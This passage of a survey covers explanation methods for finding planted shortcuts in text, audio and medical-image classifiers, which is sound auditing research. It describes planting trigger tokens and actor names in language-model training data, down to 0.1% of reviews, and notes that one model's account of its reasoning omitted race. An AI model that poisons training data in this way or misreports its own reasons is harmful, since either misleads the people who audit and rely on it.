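For organisations without clean test data, the researchers propose three measures that anyone can compute from the training table: the difference in group sizes, the AUC for predicting the protected attribute, and the difference in how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, which is meant to detect label bias. When they injected one bias at a time, each measure responded mainly to the bias it was meant to detect, except that the label-bias measure barely changed on the reoffending data. The researchers give no thresholds, so users can tell that one data set has stronger proxies than another, but not that either is safe to use.

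## Words planted in text and a cough planted in speech

Every applicant in a loan table has the same columns, so an auditor can compare one column between groups. Texts have no fixed columns, so an attribution method scores each token (a word or piece of a word) separately in every text. Developers usually view the scores as coloured highlights, which can differ greatly between methods. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four popular methods to explain one BERT model's prediction for a sentence from a film review. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names in reviews could not have used these highlights to find out.

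### Planting the words

To find out which methods to believe, Bastings and colleagues planted tokens in three English data sets, each with two labels. One consists of film-review sentences, about 20 tokens long on average. Another has whole film reviews, roughly ten times as long. The third has Wikipedia comments, 9% of which carry the label "toxic". The planted tokens, written #0 and #1, did not occur in the original data, so no ordinary text could contradict the shortcut. There were three kinds of shortcut:

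- Single token: #0 anywhere in the text means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", which sentiment classifiers are known to rely on instead of the rest of the review. The "3" alone does not predict the sentiment.

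To make a planted example, the researchers picked a random text from the data, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. They added enough of these examples to make each data set 20% larger. They did not tune this share. They wanted the model to learn the shortcut without getting worse at ordinary text. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged, so that a model could not treat every text with a strange symbol as planted.

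They then trained two kinds of model, BERT and an LSTM (an older type of network that processes text in sequence), on each of the nine combinations of data set and shortcut. They also trained comparison models on the original data.

The researchers confirmed with two checks that the models used the shortcut. Both checks used test sets in which every text contains the planted tokens and those tokens determine the label. Models that have learned the shortcut should label nearly every text correctly, and their lowest accuracy was 99.7%. Models trained on the original data should do no better than chance, and all of them scored 50%. The other words in the test texts therefore do not reveal the label, so the high accuracy of the models with a shortcut can only come from the planted tokens. On ordinary test texts, these models were on average at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the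 comparison models, too small a difference to arouse suspicion.

If a text happens to agree with its planted label, the model might draw on both the text and the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with planted tokens that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

### Precision at k and mean rank

A developer looks mainly at the top of a list of highlighted words, so the researchers scored the methods by where the planted tokens appeared in the ranking. Let $G(x)$ be the planted tokens in text $x$, $k$ their number, and $T_r(x)$ the $r$ tokens with the highest scores. Precision at k is the average, over all test texts, of

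$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k},$$

the share of the top $k$ places that planted tokens occupy. Mean rank is the average of

$$\min\{\, r : G(x) \subseteq T_r(x) \,\},$$

the number of places a reader must go down the list to find all the planted tokens.

Take an invented sentence with an ordered pair: "The #0 plot was dull but #1 charming". The token #0 comes first, so the label is 0. Suppose a method gives these scores:

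| Token | #0 | dull | charming | #1 | plot | but | was | The |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Here $k$ is 2. The top two tokens are #0 and "dull", so precision is 1/2. The reader has to go down to fourth place to find both planted tokens, #0 and #1, so the rank is 4. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2. If #1 had come last, precision would still be 1/2, but the rank would be 8. Rank therefore distinguishes a method that narrowly misses a token from one that places it far down the list.

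### Which methods found the planted words

Gradients need an extra step in text because a language model represents each token as a list of numbers (768 in the BERT model used here). The gradient for one token is therefore also a list, which the analyst has to reduce to a single score. One option is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. Another is the mean, in which positive and negative entries cancel. A third, gradient times input, multiplies each entry by the matching number in the token's list and adds up the results.

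The table gives precision on the long film reviews.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
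| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, the simple gradient with the L2 norm clearly performed best. Its precision was at least 0.96 in eight of the nine combinations, and its mean rank rounded to the ideal value in all nine. Averaging the same gradients instead of taking their norm cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this choice explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, working at the same time, found planted single tokens in the short film-review sentences only 12–13% of the time.

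The method that worked best on BERT did badly on the LSTM. With two-token shortcuts, its precision was between 0.50 and 0.56, about what a method gets if it reliably finds one of the two tokens and misses the other. The researchers suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have direct connections that skip over intermediate steps, but they did not test this. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token in context, so someone who tested only single-token shortcuts would have chosen it.

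The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. Replacing the all-zero baseline with the token BERT uses for a hidden word raised precision for single tokens in long reviews from 0.59 to 0.99, whereas using the padding token lowered it to 0.28. Explaining the model's probability instead of the raw score it is computed from (the logit) cut precision for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments from 0.69 to 0.27, but made little difference to the other gradient methods. Running integrated gradients with 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 rarely helped.

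Increasing the number of altered copies of each text that LIME used from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision for BERT on that same task from 0.67 to 0.98, while going to 3,000 added little. Knowing which method was used is therefore not enough to predict whether it will find a planted word.

These figures come from one training run per model. They also cover only models that had learned the shortcut, so they do not measure false alarms.

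Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, planted single tokens in the training data of two small relatives of BERT and tracked attributions over five passes through the data. Of the training texts, 80% began with a token that matched the label. The planted token's share of the total attribution peaked around the third pass, while accuracy on clean text was only about 2 to 5 points lower than without planted tokens. The paper's proposed warning signal, the pass after which attributions stop changing much, is less convincing because it was the third pass in every run, with or without planted tokens.

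### Classifiers built from larger language models

A made-up symbol that always predicts the label is easy to detect. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews instead. They turned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, into a classifier and replaced the names in a few training reviews, so that one actor appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. When they altered 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original name to 54% with the "negative" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" one. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that had a contradicting name. Even when only 0.1% of the reviews had planted names and only 80% of those names matched the label, accuracy on contradicting reviews fell by 4 points.

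The researchers then inserted either the "negative" actor's name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews. A useful method should score the actor's name higher than the random one, so this test does penalise false alarms. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. A new method, head-based token attribution, had as little overlap between the two sets of scores as LIME and a wider gap between their averages, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off.

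This method relies on a few attention heads that Eshuijs and colleagues found in GPT-2. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and these heads attended to the planted name and pushed the output towards a label. For each of them, the method multiplies the attention a token receives by how strongly that token's content favours one label, then adds up the results. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Names that contradicted the correct label lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, and switching off the heads reduced that loss to 6. The researchers tested only names. They warn that when a model uses the whole text, the information may collect at the final full stop, which the method would then highlight.

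Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied hate-speech detection with BERT, RoBERTa and three newer models, one from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen3. They judged explanations with a counterfactual test rather than a planted bias. They swapped words that name a social group, for example "female" for "male", and measured how much the probability of the model's verdict changed. A good explanation should give those words high scores in comments where the swap substantially changes the probability. The L2 norm again worked well and the mean considerably worse, including in the newer models. Removing tokens and rerunning the model also worked well.

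Asking a language model to spot the bias was less reliable. The researchers took 4,000 verdicts by the smaller Qwen3 model on comments that mention race and split them in half by the gradient score of the group words. The swap changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the high-scoring half and 0.09 points in the low-scoring half. When they asked the same Qwen3 model which verdicts relied on bias, it identified 86. The average change was 0.065 points for those verdicts and 2.59 points for the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B identified 399, with an average change of 4.42 points for those and 2.35 points for the rest. A model's account of its own reasons can also omit factors that affect its prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an income-prediction task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention race or marital status, although changing them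 changed its prediction.

Attributions did not help choose the fairest of several models. None of the attribution methods consistently did as well as running the swap test on a validation set, which often takes less compute. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes its attributions, so scores from different models are hard to compare.

In *Which Modality Decides?* (August 2026), Hasić, Wang and colleagues planted shortcuts in a digit classifier that receives both a picture and a text. They built it from Gemma 3, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. In one version, a line beginning "Site:" gave away the label in 2% of the inputs, and in another a small mark in the corner of the picture did so. Their method searches for edits to the picture and text that change the prediction. It then restores the original picture and the original text separately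 to measure how much each contributes, and flags predictions where the balance is unusual for that model. On this digit benchmark, flagging separated predictions that relied on a shortcut from the others with an AUC of 0.987. It works because the shortcut is rare, and Hasić and colleagues note that a common shortcut may look typical and escape notice.

### What word highlights cannot show

Even perfect highlights leave out part of the rule. With the ordered pair, a text with #0 before #1 and a text with #1 before #0 have opposite labels, but a perfect method highlights the same two tokens in both. The reader learns which tokens matter, but not that their order determines the label. Likewise, highlights on both parts of a token-in-context shortcut do not show that neither part has an effect alone. Once the highlights have narrowed the search, a counterfactual test can supply the missing information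 by swapping the two tokens, or deleting one, and checking whether the prediction changes.

Other shortcuts do not consist of particular words. A model that decides whether one sentence follows from another may learn to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. It would wrongly conclude from "The doctor paid the lawyer" that "The lawyer paid the doctor". The match between the sentences drives the answer, but highlights can only mark the matching words, and a model that had processed both sentences correctly might produce the same highlights. Shortcuts based on grammar raise the same difficulty. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule, such as two joined nouns at a certain position, from a dozen highlighted words. They chose word shortcuts for their experiment partly because highlights can at least display them.

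Tone and style are spread even more thinly across a text, so each word carries only a little of the signal. *Truth over Tricks* (2025), a study of misinformation detectors, planted shortcuts of this kind by having language models rewrite whole texts to be more positive or negative, or to change how common their words were. Large language models can have similar weaknesses. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 85.6 on standard questions when given no worked examples. It scored 96.7 or more on the tests of word overlap, but 67.4 where the shortcut involved position and 70.0 where it involved style.

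Wang and colleagues excluded models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because attributions for these models pointed mainly to that reasoning rather than to the words of the input.

### GECOBench and bias in the explanations

BERT and its successors learn from huge text collections before they are trained for a particular task, and they can carry over bias from that text even if the new training data are balanced. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this earlier learning also affects explanations. It uses GECO, which contains 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books, each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. The task is to identify the version. The researchers made two separate data sets from these sentences. In one, they changed all gendered words, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the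 heart of his Uncle". In the other, they changed only the gendered words that refer to the subject, so the same sentence becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt".

Everything else in the sentence stays the same across versions, so only the altered words are associated with the label. "Kitchen" may often appear with "she" in old novels, but in GECO it appears equally often with every label. The altered words are therefore the correct explanation for every sentence. The score, mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls on them. A method that puts 90% of its attribution on "she" and 10% on "heart" scores 0.9, even if it ignores "her". The researchers chose a lenient score because a model may need only one of the altered words.

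They compared BERT models that differed in how much of the original network they retrained. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent tokens, and attention layers combine information from different tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | All gendered words changed | Only subject words changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 65.2 | 56.6 |
| New output layer only | 98.7 | 90.2 |
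| New output layer, embeddings learned afresh | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| New output layer, embeddings adjusted | 99.8 | 97.4 |
| New output layer, embeddings and attention layers adjusted | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Small attention model trained only on GECO | 99.5 | 85.1 |

Integrated gradients gave the best explanations for all the BERT models, followed by LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. But when only the subject words were changed, most methods placed less than a quarter of their attribution on those words. None matched a baseline that does not use the model and scores each word by its statistical association with the label in the data.

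With all gendered words changed, the four retrained BERT models were almost equally accurate, but their explanations differed in quality. Mass accuracy was highest in explanations for the models with new or adjusted embeddings and unchanged attention layers. Explanations for the small model trained only on GECO were better overall. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender bias from its earlier training, which distorts the attributions.

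The evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Adjusting the attention layers as well as the embeddings made the explanations worse, even though it moved the model further from its original state. The small model is also much simpler than BERT, which could make it easier to explain whatever its training data. Mass accuracy also treats attribution on "the" and on "kitchen" as equally wrong. If a model does use "kitchen", an explanation that highlights the word describes the model correctly but still loses points. The researchers caution that developers cannot tell from an attribution alone whether an odd highlight reflects a flaw in the model or some other artefact.

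### A cough in happy speech

Explanations of audio classifiers can highlight stretches of time, as explanations of text classifiers highlight words. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, planted coughs in a collection of emotional speech. They added one of 40 recorded coughs, chosen at random, at a random moment in each recording labeled "happy", but added none to recordings labeled angry, sad or neutral. A classifier trained on the original recordings distinguished happy speech from the rest with an AUC of 0.761. With the coughs, the AUC rose to 0.943.

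The explanation method is related to LIME. It cuts a recording into 100-millisecond segments and makes about 3,000 copies, silencing 20% to 40% of the segments in each. The researchers got better results when they replaced LIME's linear model with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture combinations of segments. A segment is important if splitting on it greatly improves the trees' fit.

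For the classifier trained with coughs, the random forest located the cough with an average AUC of 0.92. This AUC measures how well the importance scores separate the segments containing the cough from the other segments in the same recording.

Bolaños and colleagues use one recording to illustrate how a classifier trained with coughs differs from an uncontaminated one. In the explanation for the classifier trained with coughs, the cough had the most importance. The classifier trained on the original speech relied mainly on the word "great", and to a lesser degree on "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". The cough had some importance there too, perhaps because a classifier trained on very few coughs reacts to an unfamiliar noise. One example is not enough to estimate how often this happens in uncontaminated classifiers.

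The researchers had chosen the random forest after testing it on spoken words, speech, music, dogs and drum hits whose positions they knew. It beat the linear methods on all five types of sound. Another common measure, which doesn't require known positions, is how much the classifier's score drops when the segments ranked most important are silenced. This measure ranked the methods differently. For the drum hits, it put SHAP first, while the comparison with the true positions put SHAP last. The method also depends on the shortcut occupying a limited stretch of time. A steady hum behind every happy recording would fill all the segments equally, so no part of the timeline would stand out.

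## Tags, lines and site labels planted in medical data

Medical images often contain marks unrelated to the disease, such as a hospital's tag, a doctor's ruler or a scanner's timestamp. If one hospital treats more severe cases than another, its tag predicts illness. Experimenters can plant close copies of these marks in the data and then measure how much of the mark an explanation covers.

### Three marks on chest X-rays

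Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted marks in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and trained classifiers to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They tested three marks separately:

- a hospital tag in the lower left corner
- bright vertical lines, which foreign material in the X-ray equipment can cause
- a slanted strip that hides a lower part of the picture, modelled on a flaw in many CheXpert images

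The training sets had the mark on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of their positive images and on none of the negative ones. The test images had the same mark at the same rate, so the AUC rose with the share of marked images and came close to 1 when every positive image had the mark.

The researchers applied five post hoc methods to one of the two classifiers, ResNet50, a widely used image network. They used LIME, SHAP and three others. Guided backpropagation traces positive signals from the output back to the pixels, Grad-CAM draws a coarse map from the network's last internal layer, and Gifsplanation generates altered X-rays and marks what changed. The other classifier, Attri-Net, is inherently interpretable and produces its own explanations.

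### Two scores for an explanation

The researchers call a planted mark a confounder, and their main score is confounder sensitivity. Let $C$ be the set of pixels that the mark covers and $T$ the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. Then

$$\text{confounder sensitivity} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|},$$

averaged over test images. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and the tag covers 200 of them. The top tenth has room for 1,000 pixels. If 150 of the tag's pixels are among them, the score is 0.75, wherever the other 850 lie. Sun and colleagues chose not to penalise attribution outside the mark because the model may also use the heart. A map of random noise would score about 0.1, and a mark that covers more than a tenth of the picture cannot score 1.

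An ideal method scores 0 when no training image had the mark, because the model could not have learned it. The score should rise with the share of marked training images.

Confounder sensitivity alone could reward a method that highlights the lower left corner of every X-ray. The other score therefore compares the explanation $A$ of an image with the mark and the explanation $B$ of the same image without it. It is the normalised cross-correlation, which for $N$ pixels is

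$$\text{NCC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{(A_i - \bar{A})(B_i - \bar{B})}{\sigma_A\,\sigma_B},$$

where $\bar{A}$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in $A$. It equals 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. An ideal method has a high correlation when no training image had the mark, because the model should use the same evidence either way. The correlation should fall as the model comes to depend on the mark. A method that always highlighted the same corner would have a correlation of 1 throughout.

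### Which methods found the marks

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both scores. SHAP was extremely good at finding tags but did poorly on the vertical lines, while Attri-Net had the best balance across the three marks. In the example images with vertical lines, only Attri-Net highlighted them in a way a person could interpret.

Sun and colleagues attribute SHAP's uneven results to the size of its image segments. The version they used scores patches of the picture, not single pixels, and a small tag is likely to fit inside one patch. Lines are harder to capture because they cross many patches. As a simplified example, suppose a picture is divided into a 10-by-10 grid of equal squares, so the highest-scoring tenth is ten squares. Two lines running from top to bottom in different columns pass through 20 squares. Even if SHAP ranks all 20 above the rest, the highest-scoring tenth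 contains only half of the lines, and the other half counts as missed.

The gradient methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivity whether or not the model had learned to use the mark, so a highlighted tag was not evidence that the model used it as a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study of tags on hand and knee X-rays had also found gradient methods ineffective.

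The researchers recommend SHAP for checking an ordinary network and take Attri-Net's results as support for inherently interpretable models. The comparison is imperfect because SHAP explained ResNet50's decisions, while Attri-Net explained its own. In the examples, SHAP tended to highlight only the mark, whereas Attri-Net also highlighted features of the enlarged heart. The researchers note that this may be because the two classifiers made their decisions differently. Attri-Net is also the researchers' own method and the only inherently interpretable model in the test. They had planned to include another, CoDA-Nets, but dropped it because it needed lengthy tuning for each experiment.

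Both scores use only images whose predicted class changed when the researchers added or removed the mark, up to 100 images per evaluation. The mark therefore influenced every scored prediction, but this rule excludes cases where the mark raised the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. A model that relies partly on the tag and partly on the heart could produce many such cases. When every positive training image had the mark, some results are missing because no prediction changed. This is surprising because the mark was most predictive in those models' training data, and the paper doesn't explain it.

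The same filter makes 0 a questionable ideal score for models that never saw the mark in training. It keeps only images where the mark changed the prediction, so an explanation that highlights the mark may be correct.

Confounder sensitivity also requires a region known in advance, and it assumes that the model uses the whole region. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) planted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, in skin images. The models focused mainly on the circle's border, so maps of the circle overlapped poorly with the full planted area.

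### How Attri-Net works

*Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023) introduced Attri-Net, and Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, extended it. For each disease $c$, one part of the model learns what it would have to change in an X-ray $x$ to make the disease disappear. It produces a map of changes $M_c(x)$, and adding the map to the X-ray gives a healthy-looking version:

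$$\hat{x} = x + M_c(x).$$

During training, another network is trained to distinguish these altered X-rays from real ones without the disease, which forces the changes to be realistic. A penalty keeps the changes small, with twice the weight for patients without the disease. The map of changes therefore shows large changes for an enlarged heart and almost none for a normal one. A logistic regression then makes the diagnosis from a shrunken version of the map alone, so multiplying the map by the regression's weights shows exactly what produced the diagnosis.

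A reader can follow this last step, but a neural network still produces the map. If the map contains a tag, the reader knows that the diagnosis used the tag, but not how the network came to include it in the map.

Attri-Net also learns an average map for each disease, called a class centre, which describes the model as a whole. To test it, Sun, Woerner and colleagues added the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to 50% of the X-rays with cardiomegaly. The text was clearly legible in the class centre for cardiomegaly, with a confounder sensitivity of 0.747. An inspector could find the tag in one picture instead of checking hundreds of separate explanations.

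A bias planted in one label can spread to another. The tag also appeared faintly in the class centre for edema, excess fluid in the lungs, although the researchers had not linked it to edema. They suggest that edema often occurs together with the condition they had linked to the tag, so the tag also predicted edema to some extent.

The researchers then retrained the model with an added term that rewarded it for using the centre of the image, away from the tag. Confounder sensitivity dropped to 0.002. This fix required knowing where the tag was. In separate tests on ordinary X-rays, training with this kind of guidance slightly lowered diagnostic performance, perhaps because the unguided model had benefited from irrelevant features.

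Without guidance, Attri-Net classified about as well as the standard networks on three chest X-ray collections. Chest X-rays may suit it particularly well because organs appear in roughly the same place in every image. The researchers had not yet tested it with doctors as users or on images with a less regular layout, such as those of tissue samples.

### Black frames around skin lesions

In an earlier study, *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) added marks to test images instead of training data. They trained a network on ordinary photographs of skin lesions to separate benign from malignant ones. They already had reason to suspect a bias in such data, because other researchers had trained a network on skin images with the lesions blacked out and it still reached an AUC above 0.73.

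To find possible shortcuts, the researchers computed an attribution map for each image, combined compressed versions of the map and the image, and clustered the results. One of the four clusters consisted mostly of images with black frames, which some skin microscopes produce. Another contained many images with rulers. When the researchers clustered only the attribution maps, which showed where the network had found evidence but not what was there, the framed images were spread over all the clusters.

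The clusters only suggested which marks might matter. The researchers then ran a counterfactual test by adding a black frame, ruler marks or a red circle to 884 images. The red circle served as a comparison because it does not occur naturally in the data. The table gives the change in the predicted score, in percentage points.

| Added mark | Average change, benign lesions | Average change, malignant lesions | Largest change |
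|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 32.0 | 30.8 | 63.7 |
| Ruler marks | 1.2 | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Red circle | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.5 |

The frames raised the number of malignant predictions on benign lesions from 31 to 228, although they usually covered no part of the lesion. The increase of 197 is 22% of the 884 images. The paper describes these images as a mix of benign and malignant lesions, so the share among benign lesions may be higher.

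Ruler marks had no more effect on average than red circles, which the network could not have learned as a shortcut. The ruler cluster was therefore a poor guide to what drove the predictions, at least on average. The evidence for the frames is much stronger, but a frame changes far more of the picture than a small red circle. A comparison with an unfamiliar border of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the link between frames and malignancy in the training data.

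Later work confirms that clustering works better for some marks than for others. Pahde and colleagues planted the microscope circle in skin images, a timestamp in images of the digestive tract, extra brightness in chest X-rays, and static noise in the first second of one channel of heart recordings. Clustering attribution maps in pixel space found the microscope circle, which always appears in the same place, but missed rulers, which occur naturally in the skin data at varying positions. The rulers clustered only when the researchers used attributions for the network's internal features instead of pixels.

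They also looked for unusual features by grouping internal features that the network used in similar ways. Extra brightness was hard to recognise with this method, though it was easy to find by clustering images. The timestamp and the static noise could be missed because they dominated the model's decisions and so did not stand out as unusual. The researchers found every planted mark with at least one method, but they knew what to look for when they chose among the methods.

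### Bias selected from real scans

Some biases in medical data are not visible at all. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) studied such cases with breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients. The task was to decide whether a single slice of a scan contains a tumour. In most of their experiments, they planted the bias by choosing which real images to include, without editing any. For example, they took all slices with tumours from Caucasian patients and all slices without tumours from Asian patients. The validation data had the same link, but a separate test set of randomly chosen patients did not.

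The researchers examined more than 100 recorded features and reported five. For one of these, vertical alignment, they did edit the images, turning some upside down. The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network.

| Feature linked to the label | ResNet-50: validation | ResNet-50: test | Transformer: validation | Transformer: test |
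|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75 | 77 | 76 | 81 |
| Ethnicity | 85 | 72 | 81 | 71 |
| Menopause status | 85 | 71 | 71 | 69 |
| Type of surgery | 70 | 74 | 75 | 77 |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99 | 52 | 99 | 55 |
| Vertical alignment | 100 | 52 | 100 | 52 |

The models based their decisions almost entirely on magnet strength and vertical alignment rather than on the tumour. They labeled images from 1.5-tesla scanners as having tumours and images from 3-tesla scanners as having none. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. Validation accuracy was near 100% within the first few rounds of training, but test accuracy was near 50%.

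The researchers describe the other three links as weak or absent. But when menopause status was linked to the label, test accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower than for the unbiased models trained on the same number of patients. The unbiased models had almost twice as many images, which may explain part of the difference. Every link was perfect in the training data, but the models relied on some much more than others.

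Won and colleagues' data set would be a hard test for most explanation methods, though they did not test any. They note that people cannot tell 1.5-tesla images from 3-tesla ones by eye. Magnet strength also affects the whole image, so there is no region for a heatmap to mark. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* makes a similar point about patients' sex and race. Networks can identify both from brain scans, but clinicians generally cannot name the features that reveal them, so a clinician might not recognise the shortcut even with a correct heatmap.

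### Testing for a feature by name

Hospitals often record the scanner, the patient's sex and similar details, so an auditor can use concept methods such as TCAV to test whether a model relies on them. These methods can raise false alarms. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) planted a microscope circle in 0 to 90% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer collection and trained a model at each rate. They then audited the model trained without the circle, using sets of images in which the circle was increasingly linked to melanoma.

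The circle's correct importance is zero at every step. A linear probe, which measures how well a simple classifier can detect the concept from the network's activations, gave the circle up to 12% of the total importance. This share rose with the correlation in the audit images, even though the model did not change. Two versions of concept activation vectors also gave the circle substantial importance. The probe and the vectors detect information that a layer contains, and when most melanoma images have a circle, they can predict the circle from the diagnosis.

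The researchers' own method, ICON, considers all the concepts and the diagnosis together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each explains, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. In the last two layers, it gave the circle less than 1% in all nine audit sets. For models trained with the circle, the circle's share of importance at the output rose from about 0 to 43% as the planted rate increased. ICON can still only assess concepts that the auditor has thought of and labeled, but it reports how much variation these concepts leave unexplained, which can be a sign that one is missing.

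### X-rays generated from the other side

A counterfactual test is more direct, but a paint tool cannot edit the direction of an X-ray beam, because the direction changes the appearance of the whole picture. Radiographers can send the beam through the chest from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often because the patient cannot stand.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadCF, a generator that produces the missing view. Given an X-ray and its recorded view, RadCF converts the X-ray into a noise-like code, then rebuilds the image from that code with the view changed. Ideally, the code preserves everything else about the patient.

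To plant a bias, they selected X-rays to make ten data sets in which the view predicted effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, more and more strongly. In the least biased, 18% of back-to-front images and 10% of front-to-back images showed effusion. In the most biased, the figures were 81% and 0.6%. They trained classifiers on each data set and counted how often the diagnosis changed when RadCF changed the view.

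The rate rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest. The AUC on real images from similarly biased test sets fell as the bias increased, staying between 0.72 and 0.84, but a developer could not tell from a low AUC that the view was the cause. Ordinary edits, such as flipping the image horizontally or changing its colours slightly, changed the diagnosis about equally often at every level of bias, so the rise in the rate reflects more than a general sensitivity to edited images.

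The test depends on the generator changing only the view. In an evaluation of RadCF, a separate classifier found the requested view in 99.6% of the altered images but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of these mismatches may be the classifier's errors. Others may be real changes to the signs of disease, in which case a changed diagnosis would be correct. The 11% rate at the lowest bias, well below 47%, gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be.

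Generated images can also help remove the shortcut. In a separate experiment at the highest level of bias, the diagnosis changed in 59% of cases without any correction and in 11.5% after the researchers added generated images with the opposite view to the training data. Duplicating the rare combinations of view and disease reduced the rate only to 47%. The AUC on real images was about the same with and without the generated images. The researchers audited with a different version of the generator, since a classifier might have learned patterns specific to the version that made the training images.

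### A hospital token in X-rays with reports

An auditor who uses RadCF must already suspect the view. Hasić and colleagues look for unusual predictions, so they don't need to suspect a particular feature in advance. The previous section described their work with planted lines in digit records. They also tested their method on 2,182 chest X-ray studies, each with a picture and a written report. The classifier, again built on Gemma 3, labeled each study normal or abnormal. In 6% of the studies, a small hospital token in the picture indicated "abnormal". When the token contradicted the other evidence, the classifier followed it 97% of the time.

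The report accounted for an average of 72% of the attribution when the token was absent, while the image accounted for 78% when it was present. The method compares each prediction's balance between report and image with that of 100 reference cases, and flags the prediction if its rank among them falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold gives a person more cases to review.

| Review threshold | Flagged among predictions that followed the token | False alarms among studies without the token |
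|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 6.7% |

These rates come from very few cases. The researchers started with ten studies in each group and repeated the analysis three times, so a false-alarm rate of 6.7% means two flags in 30. An existing method, InterSHAP, separated the two groups equally well, with a perfect AUC of 1.

The new method is also better at locating the token. The area it edited to change the prediction overlapped the token with a score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The best competing method scored 0.15. In one example, removing the token changed the answer from abnormal to normal, while editing only the report did not change the answer. Each search takes 45 to 71 seconds, so the researchers recommend the method for audits and not for use during diagnosis.

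As in the digit benchmark, the shortcut was rare, which helped the method. The token appeared in 6% of studies, whereas Sun, Koch and Baumgartner put their tag on at least 20% of the positive X-rays in every contaminated data set. If half of a hospital's pictures had such a tag, heavy reliance on the picture might be normal, and the method would be unlikely to flag it.

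## When the inspector does not know what was planted

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner knew where every mark on their chest X-rays was, and they got encouraging results from SHAP. An engineer who receives a finished model usually does not know this. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who must check a model before a hospital uses it to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. Without her knowing, the model relies on a hospital tag. Their 2022 study tested whether post hoc explanations would alert her to the problem.

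### A tag, a stripe and a blur

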